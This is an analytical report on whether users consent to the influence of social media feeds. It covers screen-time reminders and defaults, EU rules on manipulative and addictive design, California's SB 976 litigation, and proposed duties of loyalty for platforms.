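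Researchers built an app called Chirp that let people read Twitter with a modified design. For four weeks, 43 Americans used it and answered short surveys in the app, and 11 later gave interviews. According to the researchers' account in The Conversation, nearly half experienced dissociation. They were often disappointed afterwards and wished they had spent the time on something else. But some found the time meaningful, even while absorbed, because they were connecting with real people.

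This is a problem for noticing influence as well as for stopping. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) summarises research on users who could not remember what they had read. Someone who cannot remember a post an hour later will struggle to say whether it changed their mind. Researchers who ask people what influenced them may therefore get worse answers about feeds than about a short, unusual conversation with a chatbot.

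Chirp had four design changes, including lists that users could sort accounts into, a message at the end of the new posts that read "you're all caught up!", and a box that appeared every 20 minutes to ask whether they wanted to continue. The University of Washington (2022) reports that participants generally liked the changes. One, who used Twitter for work and often got drawn in, said that Chirp felt safer because a list took only a few minutes to read. To keep reading after that, she had to decide to open another list.

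A list that ends gives users a moment to decide whether to continue, which infinite scroll removes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this break lets users act on their considered preferences and close the app. But the evidence from Chirp consists of self-reports from a few dozen volunteers, and it is hard to know how many would have kept using the modified app if they could easily have switched to Twitter's own.

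### TikTok's 60-minute reminder

TikTok has tested a similar interruption on far more people. In 2023 it turned on a daily time reminder by default, set at 60 minutes for teenagers. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported the company's test results, which were included in the badly redacted Kentucky complaint. Teenagers used the app for about 108.5 minutes a day before the reminder and 107 minutes with it, a reduction of 1.4%.

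An expert for the plaintiffs in another case said TikTok's experiments found a larger reduction in use, of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Chapman and Steinberg report this figure for the company's screen-time tools in general, so the two numbers may describe different tools or different groups of teenagers. Even with the larger reduction, the average teenager in the Kentucky figures would spend more than an hour and a half a day on the app.

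TikTok apparently did not want the reminder to have a large effect. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to the complaint, TikTok judged the reminder partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. Managers would accept losing up to 5% of viewing time among minors and very heavy users. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that the company planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. TikTok disputes the complaint's account of its documents.

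If the documents are accurate, TikTok would have reconsidered a reminder that worked well, so this one's failure is poor evidence that time limits cannot work. In the self-control experiment, limits that people set for themselves cut their use by 22 minutes a day. But those people were adult volunteers, and a teenager who sees TikTok's reminder may never have wanted a limit.

### Defaults and options

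Far more people use a measure when the company turns it on for them. Chapman and Steinberg give TikTok's own figures for January 2024 to January 2025:

| Tool | How people got it | Share of users who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time reminder | On by default | 77% to 91% |
| Reminder to take a break | Had to turn it on | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminder | Had to turn it on | 0.7% to 1.8% |

Similarly, only 0.4% of teenagers turned on Instagram's optional break reminder. Meta had predicted that 99% would not use it.

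In TikTok's surveys, between 20% and 59% of users said they wanted more help managing their screen time, so low use of these tools does not prove that people are happy without them. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings. Lack of awareness explains only part of the low use, because 37% of users knew that TikTok had such tools. Even if everyone who turned on break reminders came from that 37%, only about one in 25 of those who knew about the tools had used the reminders.

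A weak default can therefore do more in total than a strong option. Suppose a break reminder saved each person who turned it on 22 minutes a day. With 1.5% of people using it, the average saving across all users would be

22 × 0.015 ≈ 0.3 minutes a day

This is about a fifth of what TikTok's default reminder saved the average teenager, and that reminder itself had little effect. A measure can have a large effect only if many people use it and it changes what they do.

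A default that users didn't choose is not evidence that they agree to it. If 91% of users have a reminder because TikTok turned it on, this shows no more about their wishes than a pre-ticked box on a cookie banner. A platform could instead start everyone with a feed that doesn't use profiling and personalise it only for those who ask. Asking would show agreement much more clearly than scrolling does now. However, the chronological feeds in the 2020 election study contained more material from untrustworthy sources, and many people would probably keep whichever feed they started with.

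### Understanding, stopping and agreeing

The measures that improved understanding, the statement of intent and DISARM's explanations, gave people new information about what the system was trying to do. Both were tested in short chats and relied on inside knowledge of the chatbot's instructions or plans. Only the platform could provide the equivalent for a feed, and it often does not know how its ranking affects people's opinions. The barking dog reduced influence without a measurable gain in understanding, so it is better described as protection. A penalty on preference shifts would also be protection, and would not need the user's attention.

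The best evidence that any of these measures helps people stop scrolling is for limits they set for themselves. Lists that end are promising, but there is less evidence for them. A feed without profiling could let people refuse personalised ranking without leaving the platform, provided the app remembers their choice. "Not interested" buttons offer less, since they let a persistent user change what she sees but do not help her stop.

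Users gain almost no understanding or freedom from an AI label that repeats what everybody knows, a setting that hardly anyone finds or a reminder that teenagers ignore. These measures give the company a record that it informed its users and offered them a choice, but people who keep scrolling afterwards have agreed to little more than they had before.

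## Laws and legal proposals

Lawmakers who doubt that people have really agreed to a feed's influence have four broad options. They can try to get better consent, ban certain kinds of influence, change the default settings, or give companies duties that apply regardless of consent. The European Union already has laws of all four kinds and has proposed more. American rules on feeds come mainly from the states and mainly protect children.

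### Telling users how a feed works

The consent rules in the General Data Protection Regulation cover how a company uses personal data, but not how that use affects people's choices. The Digital Services Act, a European law for online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 27, a platform must state in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria it uses to rank content and why some matter more than others. If it offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the feed.

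A platform can comply with Article 27 by explaining that it favours posts a user will probably reply to. It does not have to publish its weights, though X has done so, or describe how the ranking affects people's moods or opinions. The explanation is also in the kind of document that hardly anybody in the NameDrop experiments read properly. Article 27 probably helps journalists and researchers, who have a reason to read such documents, more than people deciding whether to join.

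### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, even if the user consents. The Act's preamble mentions explicit consent only in connection with medical care, such as psychological treatment. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator has to establish every element of the ban. The table applies them to the cable network discussed earlier, whose software puts a crime series at the top of a subscriber's list late at night because she watches longer when it does.

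| Element | What a regulator must show | The crime series |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses stimuli that people cannot perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, since she can see the series and nobody has lied to her |
| Impaired decision | The aim or effect is to distort her behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | Possible, if she is too tired to judge |
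| Different choice | She takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Likely, since she watches for two hours longer |
| Significant harm | The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or somebody else | Unlikely, unless she loses a great deal of sleep |

Subliminal techniques, such as pictures that flash by too quickly to see, are rarely needed in a feed, because users can see everything in it except the reason for its order. A regulator would therefore probably have to argue that the ranking is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. An engineer who wants people to watch more does not necessarily want to manipulate them, but under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system that has learned to manipulate during training can fall under the ban even if its makers never intended this.

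The preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. This puts the law closer to Klenk's view than to that of Susser and colleagues. Zaire could therefore in principle complain, even though she knew exactly why she was seeing baby products.

However, platforms have a good reply, because the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they rest on transparent algorithms and on users' own preferences and controls. Brown would object that a feed trained on pauses and clicks does not follow people's preferences in the sense that matters. A court might still accept the platform's description, especially if users have a "Not interested" button.

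The other elements are also hard to prove. X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right, but someone who reads more conservative posts and comes to agree with them has not obviously lost the ability to decide. The harm must also be significant. Small harms can count if they build up over time, but a two-degree shift in how warmly people feel about a political party is far from significant.

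The ban would fit best if a feed seriously harmed a particular person, for example by showing videos about suicide to a child. In a test by Amnesty International, TikTok's feed showed such videos to accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Article 5(1)(b) may suit a child's case better, because it bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or hardship, even if they use no manipulative technique. A regulator must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm.

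### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has a lower threshold because it does not require harm. It forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. The Act's examples include making one option more prominent than another, asking again after a user has chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join.

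The article has a large gap because it does not apply to practices that data-protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law, already covers. Data-protection authorities therefore handle dishonest cookie banners, and consumer authorities handle false claims that only two rooms are left.

Rules like this one make it easier to give or refuse consent, but they suit buttons and menus better than ranking. An app could have no deceptive buttons or menus and still show users a slanted selection of posts.

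### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed without profiling, but lets them keep the profiled feed as the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had to remember when users chose the feed without profiling, instead of returning them to the profiled one. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, had brought the case. Meta said it would appeal.

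### Risk duties and the case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act also gives the largest platforms duties that apply regardless of what users choose or consent to. Each year, they must assess whether their services, including their ranking systems, create serious risks, including to public health, elections, children and people's mental wellbeing. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

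The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has used them against what regulators call addictive design, meaning features said to encourage compulsive or excessive use. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and in particular had disregarded how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

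It also found that TikTok's time-management tools did not seem to work, because users can easily dismiss them, and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. The finding about time-management tools has good support, since the default reminder had little effect on teenagers' use in the tests described in the Kentucky complaint.

The Commission's claim that a constant supply of new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode" is weaker. The Commission also stated that research links this shift to compulsive behaviour and less self-control. Studies of habit and absorbed scrolling give some support for the claim in the everyday sense of "autopilot", but the brain scans do not show that TikTok causes this shift.

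The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, and suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the ranking system. A break that stops the feed is more promising than a video about bedtime, judging by the results when a Chinese platform promoted such videos.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The company can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision. If it loses, it could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

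Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that the Commission then made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram in July. On 6 November it addressed the content of TikTok's main feed. According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), the Commission believes that the recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content through a "rabbit hole effect", and it wants the feed changed. TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate".

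The November case may be harder than the February one. Anyone can see whether an app has infinite scroll, but it is harder to tell whether its ranking draws vulnerable people towards harmful videos. That depends on how those people behave, and audits of TikTok have produced very different results at different times. The Commission may be able to settle the question because it can demand internal data that outside auditors lack.

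### A proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. In its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission gives as one reason that digital technology has created "new and more sophisticated ways of influencing consumers' choices". The European Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law came into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

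Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would close the gap in that law by covering every trader with an online interface. Unlike the AI Act, it would not require proof that anybody suffered significant harm.

The proposal also lists design tricks that would be illegal in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. A list is useful because a regulator only has to show that a company used a listed trick, without arguing about its effect on consumers.

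Another clause in the proposal could matter more for feeds because it expressly counts continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The 2005 directive protects such decisions, but the phrase brings purchases to mind, and a person scrolling through videos buys nothing. Under the proposal, a design that manipulated people into continuing to scroll could be unfair even if it never cost them money.

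Counting continued use as a decision fits the psychology poorly, since people who scroll out of habit may not be deciding anything. But the legal definition helps these users because it lets a regulator ask whether a company improperly influenced their continued use. A platform might prefer to cite that use as proof that they were content.

The proposal gives less protection to people who are temporarily vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, and not only age or disability, can make somebody vulnerable. But the test, as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify. The cable subscriber's ordinary tiredness at eleven at night, when the software had learned to reach her, probably would not.

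The proposal's advertising rules have a similar limit. Article 12 would ban advertisements that use profiling to target people the trader knows are children, and advertisements targeted using sensitive data such as health information. It would probably ban the psychiatrist's advertisement aimed at people suspected of having depression, but it might not ban a gambling advertisement aimed at someone whose behaviour suggests loneliness. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, Article 12 leaves it out.

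### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17, on addictive design, would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that the company could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and certain interactions with AI. She does not mention personalised ranking, though it could fit the general description. If Article 17 did not cover ranking, it would let users turn off autoplay but not change how the system picks the next video.

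The Commission considered a stronger rule that would keep such features off for everyone until they asked for them. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission rejected it partly over concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

These two concerns conflict. If people value autoplay, most will turn it back on, and companies will lose little. Having it off by default would disrupt the business only if many people left it off. They might do so because they prefer to be without autoplay, or because they never change settings. The low use of TikTok's optional break reminder suggests that inertia would be a large part of the reason. But inertia is just as strong under the rule the Commission chose, where it favours the company.

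Defaults are unavoidable, so the Commission could not have stayed neutral, but it could have considered which wrong default is easier for users to correct. People who miss autoplay will notice within minutes and can look for the switch, whereas people who would be better off without it may scroll for years without thinking about the setting. This is a good argument for turning autoplay off by default, but a weaker one for changing the ranking, because users might not notice if the new feed contained less reliable material.

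Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at EDRi, the association of digital-rights groups. Her main complaint is that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design, test and profit from. In February, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had recommended that features that reward people for spending time or money be off by default. It also recommended that the law presume a design is unfair if it removes the cues that help people stop.

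She fears a repeat of cookie banners, in which companies make the controls annoying and industry then uses people's frustration to argue for weaker laws. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also warns that one of the new rules could become the next cookie banner. The comparison is only partly fair, because a cookie banner interrupts people on every new website, whereas people could set a switch in an app once, provided the app remembers it. The ban on complicated ways to refuse should also make it harder for companies to hide the switch.

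To show that the public wants more, she cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is modest evidence, because the figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer official consultations are rarely typical of the public. Even among supporters of action, 42% did not choose the opt-in rule.

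She also asks whether some features covered by Article 17 might already be manipulative under Article 10, and therefore illegal. A company could argue that users who leave such a feature on have accepted it, because the company lets them switch it off. Accepting that argument would bring back consent by inaction, which European data-protection law rejects. She wants the text to rule out this defence.

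### Objections to regulating "addictive design"

Other critics think the proposal goes too far. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". In a statement the day after the proposal appeared, ITIF (2026) argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention. It added that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use is enough to make something addictive, books and television might count too.

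ITIF is right about the diagnosis, and few Instagram users in Anderson and Wood's survey had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. But a rule about compulsive or excessive use does not need a clinical disorder to justify it, just as seat belt laws do not require dangerous driving to be an illness. The relevant question is whether people use these services more than they want to, and the phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that many do. But that experiment did not test autoplay or endless scrolling separately, so ITIF's objection has some force against a claim about any single feature.

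The complaint about books is harder to answer, because "excessive" needs a standard and people can reasonably disagree about where to set it. An off switch handles this fairly well, since a user who thinks her evening of videos was well spent can leave everything on. A ban would have to apply one standard to everybody. Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026) reports a proposal for such a ban in the Netherlands, covering all digital platforms.

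Industry also argues that existing EU law already deals with these harms. Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission this, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, and CCIA, a trade association, makes the same objection in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026). The proposal does overlap a good deal with existing law, and the Commission is already pursuing TikTok over infinite scroll under the Digital Services Act. But that Act's risk duties cover only the largest platforms, and TikTok's reaction to the Commission's findings shows that it does not accept that existing law forbids its design.

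Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive design is a predictable result of businesses depending on engagement. If so, companies barred from using one such feature will look for another. This is a reason to write a broad rule, but a broad rule also makes it hard for an honest company to know in advance what is forbidden.

### Children's access and the KIDS Act

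In September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law for children, the KIDS Act. The Commission plans to bar children under 13 from social media and make companies keep their platforms safe for older minors (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the binding part of an EU legislative text.

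For younger children, the Commission would not try to improve consent. This follows the traditional view that consent requires competence, and few people would argue that a ten-year-old can judge what a year of recommendations might do to her. A single age cutoff is harder to justify because some twelve-year-olds are more sensible than some adults, but regulators cannot assess each person individually.

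An age-based rule also requires companies to find out how old people are. The Digital Fairness Act leaves this to the KIDS Act, and states that traders need not process extra personal data to learn whether a customer is a child. Age checks may also cover adults, who would then have to hand over more information to protect children.

The Digital Fairness Act would give minors some defaults that adults would not get. In games, for example, virtual currencies would stay off for minors until a parent approved them, while adults would have to turn them off themselves.

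### California's restriction on feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from a user's past behaviour, unless a parent gives verifiable consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, adds that the law switches personalisation off by default for minors and limits their default feed to one hour a day. By 2027 platforms must also assess whether a user is a minor.

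Parental consent solves the problem that children aren't competent to consent, but it doesn't ensure that parents understand what they are agreeing to. Parents usually know less than their children about what the children's feeds show, and no company can tell them what a feed will show next month. The law does at least require someone to opt in before personalisation starts.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube sued, arguing that choosing what goes into a teenager's feed is speech that the US First Amendment protects. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated a platform's moderation choices as protected expression. The court left open whether the same applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

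On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the contested parts of SB 976 while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a company that removes videos about self-harm is judging what is good or bad. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his view, a platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that somebody will watch them, not because its directors like cats.

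The distinction between removing posts and predicting clicks is sensible, but "mirror" oversimplifies what a ranking system does. The predictions reflect the user, if imperfectly, but the platform chooses how much weight each one gets. Twitter's users also did not prefer the political posts that its ranking picked for them, so those selections differed from what users said they wanted.

The companies could use this to argue that weights express a judgement about what makes a good feed. But in the damages trials they have tried to avoid blame for what their systems promote, and a platform that calls its ranking its own speech may find it harder to say that users alone are responsible for what they see. Critics of feeds say that ranking powerfully influences people, but in an American court they benefit from describing it as calculation without a message. Both of the critics' claims can be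 true, because something can influence people without expressing anything, as a slot machine does.

Davila's ruling was preliminary, and any appeal goes to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The companies can appeal immediately because American law allows this when a judge refuses an injunction, but they must wait until the case ends to appeal over their Section 230 defence. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected most of an earlier challenge to SB 976, which the trade association NetChoice had brought on behalf of its members. The court held that whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about each company's algorithm, so an association could not argue the point for all its members, and companies such as Meta would have to raise it themselves.

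If the ruling stands, other states will have a model to copy. The ruling does not cover adults, though, and a law that turned off personalisation for everybody would face a stronger objection, because adults have their own right to receive what they want to read.

### Duties of loyalty

An American proposal would protect adults without asking them to choose anything. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that some online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of a person who depends on them. Patients have to reveal private facts, cannot easily check the doctor's work and would suffer if the doctor abused their trust. Balkin thinks users are in a similar position with a platform that knows a great deal about them and whose workings they cannot see, so the company should owe them duties of care,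 confidentiality and loyalty.

Richards and Hartzog, who also described the pathologies of digital consent, proposed a duty of loyalty in 2021. It would bar companies that people trust with their data and online experiences from using that data or designing tools in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018 and that Congress has not passed, would make a narrower version federal law. It would bar a company from using people's data to benefit itself at their expense if this would foreseeably cause them material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

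The network gains from the cable subscriber's late nights and she loses sleep, so it could well be breaking a general duty to respect her best interests. But it would probably not be breaking the duty in the bill, because two hours of lost sleep is hardly a material physical harm, and suggesting a crime series is not highly offensive.

A legal duty to act in users' interests would have the advantage of not depending on whether they notice anything, read a notice, understand a ranking formula or find a switch. But somebody else would have to decide what their interests are. A court that relied on viewing records would repeat the platform's mistake of treating what people watch as what is good for them. If it relied on its own view of what is good for them, it could be accused of paternalism. Asking users what they want is probably the best of the three options, though their stated wishes can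 also be mistaken.

The best-known critics of the information fiduciary idea are Lina Khan, who later headed the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they argue that the comparison with doctors fails. A doctor may be paid for an unnecessary test, but medicine as a whole does not depend on keeping patients ill. Facebook earns most of its money by holding people's attention and selling advertisers access to it. A strict duty of loyalty would therefore forbid much of its business, while a weak one would leave the harmful parts alone and let the company call itself trustworthy.

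Critics also see a conflict between a duty of loyalty to users and company law. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If directors also owed loyalty to users, their duties would conflict whenever a feature raised revenue but made users' lives worse. Balkin replied in 2020 that directors already have to obey the law, even when breaking it would be more profitable. A factory's directors cannot poison a river to benefit shareholders, and a duty to users would limit directors in the same way.

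Balkin's answer deals with the formal conflict but leaves the practical one. Every decision about ranking would involve some trade-off between engagement and users' interests, and the people making it would still have bonuses that depend on revenue. Disloyalty in a formula whose weights change within hours would also be much harder for a regulator to measure than a factory's discharge, unless the law gave the regulator access to the company's experiments.

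Khan and Pozen's deeper worry is that the proposal would try to improve how the dominant platforms behave while leaving their size and business model intact. They would rather lawmakers considered structural remedies, such as stronger competition law and limits on the business model itself. One often-suggested remedy is to make networks work with each other, so that users could move to a rival with a different ranking and still reach their friends. This would make refusal easier, which neither a duty of loyalty nor a better consent form can do. It would help less with TikTok, where the students who wanted everyone to leave feared missing what their classmates were watching rather than losing touch with them.
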